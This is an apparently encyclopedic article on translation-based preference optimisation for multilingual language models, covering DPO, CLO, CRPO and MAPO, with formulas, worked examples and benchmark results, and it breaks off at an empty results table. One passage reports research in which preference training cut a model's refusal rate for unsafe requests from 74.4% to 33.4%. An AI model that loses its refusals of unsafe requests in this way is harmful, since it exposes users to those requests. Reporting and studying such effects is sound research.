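# Translation-based preference optimisation for multilingual language models

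## Preference training and the gap between English and other languages

Translation-based preference optimisation is a group of methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer better in languages other than English. Most models answer best in English, so these methods use their English answers as a reference. They build pairs of better and worse answers in another language (the target language) and train the model to prefer the better one. Translation supplies the text of the pairs, the score that ranks them, or both. Most published tests use models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their results may not apply to the far larger commercial systems.

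### Why the English answers are better

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of mostly English text. *mCoT* (2024) lists the shares for PaLM, a 2022 Google model: 78% English, 3.5% German, 0.4% each for Japanese and Chinese, and under 0.1% each for Swahili, Bengali, Telugu and Thai. In *PLUG*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this imbalance the primary reason models follow instructions less well outside English. In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) also blame the smaller sets of examples that developers use after pre-training, which lean towards English too.

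The gap between English and other languages can be very wide. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave several models the same school mathematics problems in ten languages. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 baseline solved 43.2% of them in English, 22.4% in Chinese and 5.2% in Swahili. GPT-4, a much larger model, solved 80.0% in English and 64.4% in Swahili, but only 17.6% in Bengali. These figures are for 2023 models and are now out of date.

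A language's share of the training text only partly determines how well a model performs in it, though. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports surprisingly high accuracy for the largest PaLM model in Swahili and Bengali, languages with less than 0.01% of its training text. A large model apparently applies much of what it learned in English to other languages, and translation-based training depends on this transfer. Later training can add only a little when pre-training has left a model with almost no grasp of a language, a limit that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) concede for their own method (LIDR) in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*.

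A cruder failure is to answer in the wrong language, for example by replying in English to a question in Japanese. A test that checks only the final number of a calculation will still count such an "off-target" answer as correct if the number is right, so researchers have to measure this fault separately. Yang and colleagues ran a language detector over the mathematics answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, and found that 28.0% of its answers to Japanese problems and 33.6% of those to Chinese problems were off-target, against 1.6% for German. GPT-4 also marked the model's open-ended answers far lower in Japanese than in English. When a method improves a model's answers to open questions, part of the gain may therefore come from the model staying in the right language.

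### Preference pairs, reward models and PPO

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To get one that answers questions, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers. SFT shows the model only good answers, so preference data adds examples of worse ones. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one.

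The older way of using such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* for how good people would find it. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores. That chance is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when answer 1 scores 2 points higher.

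In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning method, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text that resembles its training data. PPO works, but She and colleagues count four sub-models in the procedure and call the training complex and costly.

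Both stages rely on human comparisons. Yang and colleagues describe good preference data in languages other than English as scarce and expensive, particularly for languages with few resources. Judging two Bengali answers about tax law takes a Bengali reader who knows some tax law, and the work has to be repeated for every language. Even a small test set takes a lot of work. *OMGEval* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needed two annotators and a reviewer for each language, all with master's degrees in its linguistics, to prepare 804 questions.

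### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from the same objective as PPO, which is to maximise the score *r* minus β times the drift from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

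Rearranging the formula gives the score in terms of the model: *r* equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, with nothing in it but the probabilities of answers:

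$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_w the chosen answer and *y*_l the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to answer *y*. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The shift Δ(*y*) measures how far training has moved the log-probability of answer *y*. Each logarithm is a sum of log-probabilities over the answer's tokens, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A larger β makes a given shift count for more, so the loss gets small with less movement away from the reference model. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

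This example uses invented numbers, with a Spanish prompt, a chosen answer of ten tokens and β = 0.1. The last column is for the likelihood term explained below.

| Invented example | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | DPO loss | DPO loss plus likelihood term (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0.693 | 2.693 |
| After training, case A | −17 | −23 | 0.371 | 2.071 |
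| After training, case B | −24 | −30 | 0.371 | 2.771 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so both shifts are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. The rejected answer is the more probable one at this point, but that doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the shifts. In case A, the chosen answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 5. Multiplying the difference of 8 by β gives a margin of 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss has dropped to 0.371. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence on the next update is proportional to σ of the negative margin, which here has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

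### What the likelihood term guards against

Case B is a bad outcome, even though it has the same DPO loss as case A. The chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 4 and the rejected answer's by 12, so the difference is again 8. The chosen answer is now about 55 times less probable than before training (e⁴ ≈ 55), and the lost probability has gone to other answers that nobody rated.

Chosen answers also lose probability in real training, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Sometimes this is harmless because the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but it can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning. When they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe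 requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity in meaning as an important factor, and finds that chosen answers lose probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

The usual remedy adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cdot \left(-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right)$$

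The new term is small when the chosen answer is probable. Dividing by |*y*_w|, the answer's length in tokens, stops long answers from dominating, and α sets the weight of the term. In the invented example with α = 1, case A now has a loss of 2.071 and case B has a loss of 2.771, which is worse than with no training.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the likelihood term on English school mathematics with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One round of plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%. Adding the likelihood term, with the same pairs, raised it to 73.1% and made the chosen answers more probable, whereas plain DPO had made them less probable. SFT on the chosen answers alone reached 65.2%, but it made both the chosen and the rejected answers more probable. This is a strong result for combining DPO with the likelihood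 term, though it comes from one model and one kind of task. In the refusal experiment, however, Razin and colleagues got further by filtering out the pairs with the most similar answers than by adding the term.

The term amounts to SFT on the chosen answer, so when that answer is a translation, the model learns to reproduce it along with any translationese (the unidiomatic traits that mark a text as translated). Yang and colleagues include the term, whereas She and colleagues use plain DPO on pairs of solutions to the same arithmetic problem by the same model. Average accuracy rose for every model She and colleagues tested, even though such solutions may well be similar, which might be expected to cause displacement.

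### On-policy data

Developers can take the answers in a pair from an existing collection or sample them from the model being trained. Sampled answers, known as on-policy data, contain the model's own mistakes, which another system may never make. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for sampled answers. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

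On-policy data becomes outdated during training because the model changes while the pairs stay fixed. Online DPO, which *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) contrasts with standard DPO, samples new pairs throughout training and uses a reward model to rank them. Iterative DPO, which both MAPO and LIDR use, is a compromise that samples a new set of pairs between rounds. LIDR's data is hard to classify as on-policy because its chosen answers in the target language are the model's own translations of its English answers. The model wrote them when told to translate, and might never have given such answers if asked the original question directly.

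### The English anchor and the four uses of translation

Where human judges are missing in the target language, translation-based methods use an English anchor, either an answer or a preference ranking, that answers in the target language have to match. If the anchor is an answer, the model solves a problem in English and then several times in, say, Thai, and the Thai solution closest to the English one becomes the chosen answer. If the anchor is a ranking, someone has already marked one English answer as better than another, and their Thai translations keep the same ranking. Both approaches assume that the English side is right more often than the target-language side, and that the reasons it is right still hold after translation. This seems safe enough for arithmetic but is much less obvious for a question about wedding customs.

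In *EnAnchored-X2X*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) also use English as a reference in preference training, but they aim to improve translation between non-English languages rather than answers to users' questions.

Translation can enter preference training at four places, and errors cause different problems at each. Prompts can be translated, as in LIDR, for which Yang and colleagues used Google Translate to put 1,000 English prompts into other languages. If a prompt is mistranslated, both answers in the pair respond to the wrong question. Answers can also be translated, and a clumsy translation marked as chosen teaches the model to write clumsy prose.

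Translation can also provide the score for a preference pair without changing its text. In MAPO, the model writes both answers directly in the target language, and a separate translation model computes how probable the English answer would be as a translation of each. The answer with the higher probability becomes the chosen one, so an error in the score can swap the chosen and rejected answers. Translation can affect evaluation too, since most test questions are translated from English and an evaluator may also translate answers before scoring them. A model trained on translated text could then do well on a translated test partly because the two resemble each other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is small for LIDR because the model's own translations differ from the machine translations in the tests.

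### The tests

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems from GSM8K that human translators translated into ten other languages. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) lists these as Bengali, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Chinese. The MAPO and LIDR experiments also cover ten languages, but they include English instead of Telugu. The score is the share of correct final answers. With 250 problems, chance can move a score near 50% by about six percentage points either way, so a small gain in a single language is weak evidence of improvement.

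MSVAMP is larger and easier to produce. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SVAMP, another English set of arithmetic word problems, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. It covers the same ten languages, including English. Models trained on GSM8K problems have not been trained on these, so MSVAMP gives some idea of whether an improvement extends beyond the training material.

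Open questions have no answer key, so a judge, usually GPT-4, compares two answers. Zhang and colleagues created X-AlpacaEval by hiring professional translators to translate the 805 instructions of the English AlpacaEval test into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The main leaderboard of Yang and colleagues covers English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, and their direct comparisons between versions of their own model add Chinese. X-AlpacaEval averages from two papers can therefore cover largely different languages.

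OMGEval starts from the same English questions and covers Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish and Arabic. GPT-4 first translated the questions, and Liu and colleagues had annotators adapt those that presuppose an American setting. For example, "Who is Larry Page?" became a question about Ma Huateng, the founder of Tencent. Annotators adapted between 181 (Russian) and 231 (Chinese) of the 804 questions, and the rest are straightforward translations.

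A model's win rate depends on its opponent. Liu and colleagues compare each model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Yang and colleagues use the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo for their X-AlpacaEval leaderboard, so a 20% win rate on one test is not comparable to 20% on the other. Judges also tend to prefer long answers, so a model can win more often by padding its answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this by using a statistical model to estimate how much the difference in length swayed the verdicts. It gives the share of comparisons the evaluated model would be expected to win if both answers were equally long.

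## Translating English preference pairs

The simplest way to get preference pairs for a language that has none is to translate English ones. In large public English collections, a judge, often another language model, has already marked the better of two answers to each prompt. A developer machine-translates the prompt and both answers, keeps the original labels, and trains on the result. Training usually starts with SFT on the translated preferred answers, followed by DPO as in English. The method is cheap because nobody has to read the target language, but this also means that a ranking can become wrong in translation without anyone noticing.

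### When the ranking survives translation

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. The chosen answer is ten minutes and the rejected answer is forty. Ten minutes is still right in Swahili, and even a clumsy translation leaves the chosen answer better. More generally, let *g* be the amount by which the chosen answer is better in English, and let *c* and *r* be the quality that the chosen and rejected answers lose in translation. The ranking survives if

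$$g > c - r$$

so a poor translation system leaves the ranking intact as long as it damages both answers about equally. The pairs most at risk have a small *g*, where one mistranslated word in the chosen answer can reverse the order. Since both answers are translations, translationese largely cancels out of the comparison, though a likelihood term would still teach it to the model.

The inequality assumes that readers of both languages value the same things, but some English preferences have no counterpart in other languages. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) prepared SFT data for a family of Hebrew models. They left one English dataset untranslated because it contained style rules such as answering in all capitals, and Hebrew has no capital letters. They also removed conversations where users ask for a translation, since the original sentence and its translation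 could both become the same Hebrew text.

Translation can also remove the difference between the two answers in a preference pair. If the rejected answer's only fault is a grammatical error, the translation system may correct it, and DPO then trains the model to prefer one of two equally good answers.

### Okapi

An early system, *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), collected preferences by translating in the opposite direction, into English. ChatGPT first translated 158,000 English instructions and answers into 26 languages. Lai and colleagues used 52,000 of these for SFT in each language, and the resulting model wrote four answers to each of another 42,000 instructions. ChatGPT then translated those answers into English and ranked the translations by correctness, coherence and naturalness. Lai and colleagues did this because they considered ChatGPT a better judge in English. They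 trained a reward model on the rankings and ran PPO on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

The pairs therefore contain the model's own target-language text, and translation affects only how the answers are ranked. This avoids training on translated answers at the preference stage but makes "naturalness" hard to judge. A clumsy Telugu sentence may turn into smooth English before ChatGPT ranks it, and the reward model then gets no signal that the original was clumsy.

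Lai and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions of the open multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's first LLaMA. They compared PPO with SFT on all 158,000 translated examples, so both versions drew on the same instructions. On average, PPO scored 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher on ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), but less than one point higher on MMLU (professional and academic knowledge). In the seven languages with the fewest resources, BLOOM's ARC score rose from 24.7% to 25.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. All three tests are multiple-choice, and ChatGPT translated them too, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of written answers.

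*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses Okapi's 42,000 comparisons per language for both DPO and reward models. The answers in those comparisons come from small 2023 models, so they are off-policy for newer models.

### Dicta-LM 3.0

Shmidman and colleagues used direct translation to create preference data for Dicta-LM 3.0, which comes in sizes of 1.7, 12 and 24 billion parameters. They sampled 150,000 English pairs from the Tulu 3 preference mixture, a public collection, and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model. They also kept English pairs in the training set, aiming for an even mix of the two languages.

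To add on-policy data, they generated a new answer to each prompt in 15% of the set with their 24-billion-parameter instruct model, which answers without a separate reasoning section. GPT-4o then judged whether the new answer was better than the original chosen one. These answers are strictly on-policy only for the 24-billion-parameter model, since the smaller models also train on its output.

A few thousand more pairs corrected specific habits. For example, after a long web-search result in another language, the model tended to continue in that language. To correct this, Shmidman and colleagues sampled better answers by adding an instruction to reply in Hebrew or English, then deleted the instruction from the finished pair. The final set has 260,000 pairs.

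Only the instruct models were trained on the full set. The released 24-billion-parameter chat model is a reasoning version, and its DPO stage was 30 steps on the habit-correcting pairs. Dicta-LM 3.0 is evidence that developers find the method practical, but Shmidman and colleagues report no comparison of models trained with and without the translated pairs, so we can't credit the method for the models' good Hebrew scores.

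### CLO: preferring the right language

In a translated pair, both answers to a Swahili prompt are in Swahili, so the pair doesn't mark an off-target answer, such as one in English, as wrong. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called CLO, in which the two answers differ only in language.

CLO needs no quality ranking. It starts with an English prompt *x*ₑ and a good answer *y*ₑ and translates them into *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ. For the target-language prompt, *y*ₜ is the chosen answer and *y*ₑ the rejected one. For the English prompt, the roles are reversed, which protects the model's English. In the notation of the DPO loss, with the prompt now written out:

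$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLO}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} - (1-\lambda)\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_t \mid x_t)-\Delta(y_e \mid x_t)]\big) + \log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_e \mid x_e)-\Delta(y_t \mid x_e)]\big)\Big]$$

Here the likelihood term 𝓛_NLL is −log π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ), so it applies only to the target-language answer. λ is 0.5. Training changes only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

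Lee, Hong and colleagues took 6,400 highly ranked English examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and translated them with M2M100, a 1.2-billion-parameter translation model. They trained five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in six languages. With GPT-4o as judge, CLO won more than half of its comparisons with SFT in every target language, though several of the Mistral-7B results were too close to 50% to count as wins. Its highest win rate was 83.0%, for Llama-3-8B in Swahili.

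Other tests of the same Swahili model showed more modest gains. Its reading comprehension score was 42.6%, against 42.0% for SFT, and its score on a translated knowledge test rose from 27.6% to 33.4%. GPT-4o was told to take answers in the wrong language into account, so much of the 83.0% may come from the model switching from English to Swahili.

Training only the attention layers also seems to work better for some languages than others. For Llama-2 in Swahili, it won only 29.7% of comparisons with CLO training of the whole network. In Chinese and Korean, it did slightly better than full training.

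### CRPO: four answers in one ranking

CLO teaches the model which language to use but not which of two Swahili answers is better. Translated pairs do the reverse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, combine the two in CRPO (cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation). For each target-language prompt, CRPO ranks four answers, from best to worst:

1. the chosen answer in the target language
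2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

Language therefore decides the order only between answers of the same quality, and a good English answer ranks above a bad Swahili one, even though the method is meant to improve Swahili. In a pilot study, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that models learn to use the right language much more easily than they learn to tell good answers from bad. If every Swahili answer ranked above every English one, models could learn to prefer Swahili without learning to prefer good answers.

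Four answers make six comparisons, and the loss adds them up with different weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i \succ j} w_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad s_i = \beta\,\Delta(y_i \mid x_t)$$

The sum covers every pair in which answer *i* should rank above answer *j*. Since log(1 + e^(−*z*)) equals −log σ(*z*), each comparison is an ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight *w*. The likelihood term again covers only the chosen target-language answer, and λ is 0.8. The weights in the main experiments are

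$$w_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of places between the two answers when the model's current scores *s* put them in order. *G* is a fixed value for each answer, called its gain. Lee, Kim and colleagues set the gains to 9, 7, 5 and 4, from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The usual formula would give 7, 3, 1 and 0, which they rejected because the large gap at the top puts too much emphasis on language.

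The weights can be worked out for a model that already has the four answers in the right order:

| Higher answer | Lower answer | Difference | Gain gap | Places apart | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, target | Chosen, English | Language | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Chosen, English | Rejected, target | Quality, against language | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Rejected, target | Rejected, English | Language | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
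| Chosen, target | Rejected, target | Quality | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Chosen, English | Rejected, English | Quality | 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Chosen, target | Rejected, English | Both | 5 | 3 | 0.35 |

Lee, Kim and colleagues justify their gains on the grounds that the quality gaps within a language (4 and 3) exceed the language gap between the two chosen answers (2). But after the discount for distance, that language comparison outweighs either pure quality comparison. Quality still has the greater influence overall because of the second row. The four comparisons that favour the better answer have a combined weight of 2.0. Those that favour the target language total about 1.5, and the second row counts against them with a weight of 0.74.

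To test the order, Lee, Kim and colleagues swapped the middle two gains for Llama-3-8B, so that any target-language answer ranked above any English one. The win rate fell by about 2 to 3 points in Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, which could be due to chance with 805 test questions. In Swahili, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 67.1%, and the usual gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0 also did better, at 66.5%. The case for putting quality first is weakest in Swahili, one of the two languages where CRPO was supposed to help most.

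### What CRPO achieved

For the main experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues sampled 3,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback and translated them with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat. They kept 10% for testing and trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B separately in five languages. They compared CRPO with CLO and with DPO on translated pairs. The DPO baseline also used the English originals under English prompts, and its likelihood term had the same weight as CRPO's.

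The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) against the SFT model on translated AlpacaEval questions. A score of 50 means the method was no better than SFT, and chance can move a score by about 3.5 points either way.

| Model | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | DPO on translated pairs | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| | CLO | 56.4 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.2 |
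| | CRPO | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO on translated pairs | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| | CLO | 58.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| | CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO on translated pairs | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| | CLO | 55.2 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| | CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

With all three models, DPO on translated pairs beat SFT in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but lost to it in Swahili and Bengali. CRPO beat DPO in all 15 combinations of model and language. In Swahili and Bengali, however, Llama-2-7B still did worse with CRPO than with SFT, and Mistral-7B did about the same with both.

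gpt-5-chat both translated the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. As a partial check, a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the results in four of the languages. It gave CRPO the highest average score of the four methods, including SFT, in every case except Llama-2-7B in Indonesian. Unlike gpt-5-chat, it scored DPO slightly above SFT for Llama-3-8B in Swahili.

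The gains in Swahili are much smaller on the knowledge and reading comprehension tests. On the translated knowledge test, Llama-3-8B scored 37.0% with CRPO and 36.0% with DPO on translated pairs. On reading comprehension, it scored 49.2% with CRPO and 47.6% with DPO. CRPO seems to have changed how the model answers open questions in Swahili much more than what it knows or understands.

These results depend on more than ranking four answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues also tried PRO, an earlier ranking method that compares each answer with all those below it and has no weights based on position. For Llama-3-8B in Swahili, PRO won only 11.4% of comparisons with SFT, before any correction for length, against 62.2% for CRPO. The PRO models generally answered in the right language, but the answers were poor.

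### Why Swahili and Bengali went the other way

After DPO training on Swahili and English pairs, Llama-3-8B won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model in English but only 46.2% in Swahili. Llama-2-7B shows the same pattern, so the damage from DPO was specific to the target language.

Lee, Kim and colleagues blame unstable training in languages that the base model handles poorly. A model that is weak in Bengali may not distinguish what makes one Bengali answer better than another, in which case DPO adjusts it based on accidental features. The English answers in CRPO's ranking would then help because the model can distinguish between those. This explanation fits the results for Llama-3-8B. It also fits the failure of Llama-2-7B even with CRPO, if the older model is too weak in both Swahili and Bengali. It remains an interpretation, since no experiment varies how much of either language a model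 was trained on.

Answers in the wrong language could also explain part of the difference, because gpt-5-chat penalised them and the translated pairs used for DPO never use an English answer to a Swahili prompt as the rejected answer. But CLO trains models not to answer in the wrong language, and it also did worse than SFT in both languages. Counting each model's wrong-language answers would show how much of the difference they explain.

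Worse translations are another possible explanation. If gpt-5-chat is less reliable in Swahili and Bengali, more pairs will have the wrong answer marked as chosen. CRPO used the same translations and still won with Llama-3-8B, so the pairs can't have been useless. But CRPO's English answers don't depend on translation and could have made up for some of the errors.

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue in *CAPO* that tokenisation can make the same preference give different margins in different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. DPO treats all margins alike. They add a term to the loss based on the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities and drop the reference model. They tested the method on held-out pairs of a raw machine translation and its human correction, treating the correction as the preferred answer. The method's reward accuracy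 was 16% higher than DPO's on average.

This only weakly supports the tokenisation account. Log-probabilities are negative, so the added ratio shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable, which is the opposite of the effect they describe. Their experiments also left out Swahili and Bengali. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, which tokenisers generally handle more efficiently than Bengali script, yet DPO on translated pairs failed in both languages.

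The training set-up also matters. CLO won 83.0% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B in Swahili in its original experiments, but only about 44% with the same base model and language in the CRPO experiments, which were run by a team that included two of CLO's creators. The second team used different English data, fewer examples, a different translation system, a lower learning rate and a different judge.

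The SFT baseline also changed, which may account for much of the drop. Lee, Hong and colleagues found that their SFT models tended to answer in English when prompted in low-resource languages, a fault CLO could easily correct. An SFT model trained on better translations may already answer in Swahili, and a method that teaches only the choice of language would then improve it little.

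## Scoring a model's own answers with a translation model

Using translated preference pairs requires a ranked English dataset and means training the model on machine-translated text. MAPO (multilingual-alignment-as-preference optimisation) avoids both by ranking answers that the model itself generates in the target language. She et al. designed the method for mathematics, assuming that correct reasoning is the same in every language.

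### How the score works

For a problem that exists in both English and Thai, the model's English solution is the anchor *ȳ*, and its *n* sampled Thai solutions are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Sampling is partly random, so the Thai solutions differ and some may be wrong.

A translation model would normally take a Thai text and write an English one, picking each token according to the probabilities it computes. In MAPO it writes nothing. It receives a Thai solution together with the finished English solution, and the procedure records the probability of each English token in turn. This is called forced decoding, and the product of the probabilities is the score:

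$$s(y_i) = P(\bar{y} \mid y_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\bar{y}_t \mid \bar{y}_{<t},\, y_i)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the English solution, and *ȳ*_{<t} is the English tokens before position *t*. The Thai solution with the higher score becomes the preferred one. If a Thai solution takes the same steps with the same numbers as the English one, each English token is easy to predict from it. If it subtracts where the English solution adds, several English tokens become improbable and the score drops.

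In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) write the formula in the opposite direction, as the probability of the target-language answer given the English one. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because their introduction describes the original direction and they generated their preference data with the scripts that She and colleagues released.

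The direction would affect which solutions score well. In the original, all *n* scores are probabilities of the same English text, so a Thai solution's length alone doesn't lower its score. In the reverse direction, each extra Thai token would multiply the score by another number below one, so short solutions would have an advantage unless someone corrected for length. The reverse score would also depend on how natural the Thai is. The original score takes the Thai only as input, so a clumsy sentence can score well if its meaning is clear. Okapi had a similar weakness, because ChatGPT translated its answers into English before ranking them.

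### The mashed-potato problem

She et al. illustrate the effect of training with a problem from MSVAMP. In the problem, 182 students suggested adding mashed potatoes to a menu, and 166 more students suggested bacon than mashed potatoes. The task is to find how many suggested bacon.

The model solved this problem in English, with 182 + 166 = 348. Before MAPO training, its Chinese solution treated mashed potatoes as the more popular choice and answered 182 − 166 = 16. The Chinese question is a rather clumsy literal translation, which may have contributed to the mistake. After training, the Chinese solution matched the English one almost word for word and reached 348.

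The published scores for the two Chinese solutions are 2.65 and 0.97, and lower is better. She and colleagues label them perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It comes from the average loss per token:

$$\ell(y_i) = -\frac{1}{T}\log P(\bar{y} \mid y_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\ell(y_i)}$$

No probability exceeds one, so ℓ can't be negative and perplexity can't be below 1. A value of 0.97 is therefore not a perplexity. The likeliest explanation is that the published numbers are values of ℓ itself, which would convert as follows:

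| Chinese solution | Answer | Published value, read as ℓ | Typical probability per English token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 2.65 | 7% | 14.2 |
| After training | 348 | 0.97 | 38% | 2.6 |

This is an inference, since She and colleagues don't explain the values. The ranking is the same either way, because perplexity rises whenever ℓ does. If one model had sampled both solutions, the second would have been the chosen answer and the first the rejected one.

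### DPO, repeated DPO and PPO

For DPO, every two target-language solutions to a problem form a pair, so *n* samples give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with no likelihood term, and the English solution doesn't appear in it.

DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair with almost equal scores counts as much as one with a wide gap. When every pair is used, most solutions are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. With four samples, the second-best solution is chosen in two pairs and rejected in one. If only the best of the four is correct, three of the six pairs train the model to prefer one wrong solution to another.

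She and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO, with newly sampled solutions each time, and used the third for their main results.

In the PPO version, the translation model takes the place of the reward model. Training maximises the average of

$$P(\bar{y} \mid y_i) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where π_SFT is the model before this training and the second term limits drift from it. Taken literally, the formula would hardly work, because the probability of a whole solution is minute. For an English solution of 40 tokens, an average loss of 0.97 means a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, far too small to have any influence beside the drift term. The working version presumably uses a logarithm or a per-token average. DPO doesn't have this problem because it needs only the ranking.

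### The training set-up

MAPO needs a model that can already solve some problems in the target language. She and colleagues used five models, all trained with SFT on GSM8K problems and solutions translated into nine languages. Chen and colleagues made MathOctopus from Llama 2, in 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes. MetaMathOctopus, in the same two sizes, starts from a version of Llama 2 that is better at mathematics in English. MistralMathOctopus is similar but builds on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

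She et al. took 1,700 preference problems from three of the eight tasks in NumGLUE, an English arithmetic benchmark, and used ChatGPT to translate the questions into the same nine languages. They scored the answers with NLLB-600M, a small open translation model from Meta, and two other translation models gave similar results. DPO ran for at most 1,000 steps, which took about four hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

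The main comparison is with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the sampled solutions that reach the correct final number and uses them for another round of SFT. Unlike MAPO, it needs an answer key.

### Results on the mathematics tests

The table gives average accuracy (%) over ten languages, including English.

| Base model | MSVAMP: before | MSVAMP: SFT on own correct answers | MSVAMP: MAPO | MGSM: before | MGSM: SFT on own correct answers | MGSM: MAPO |
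|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
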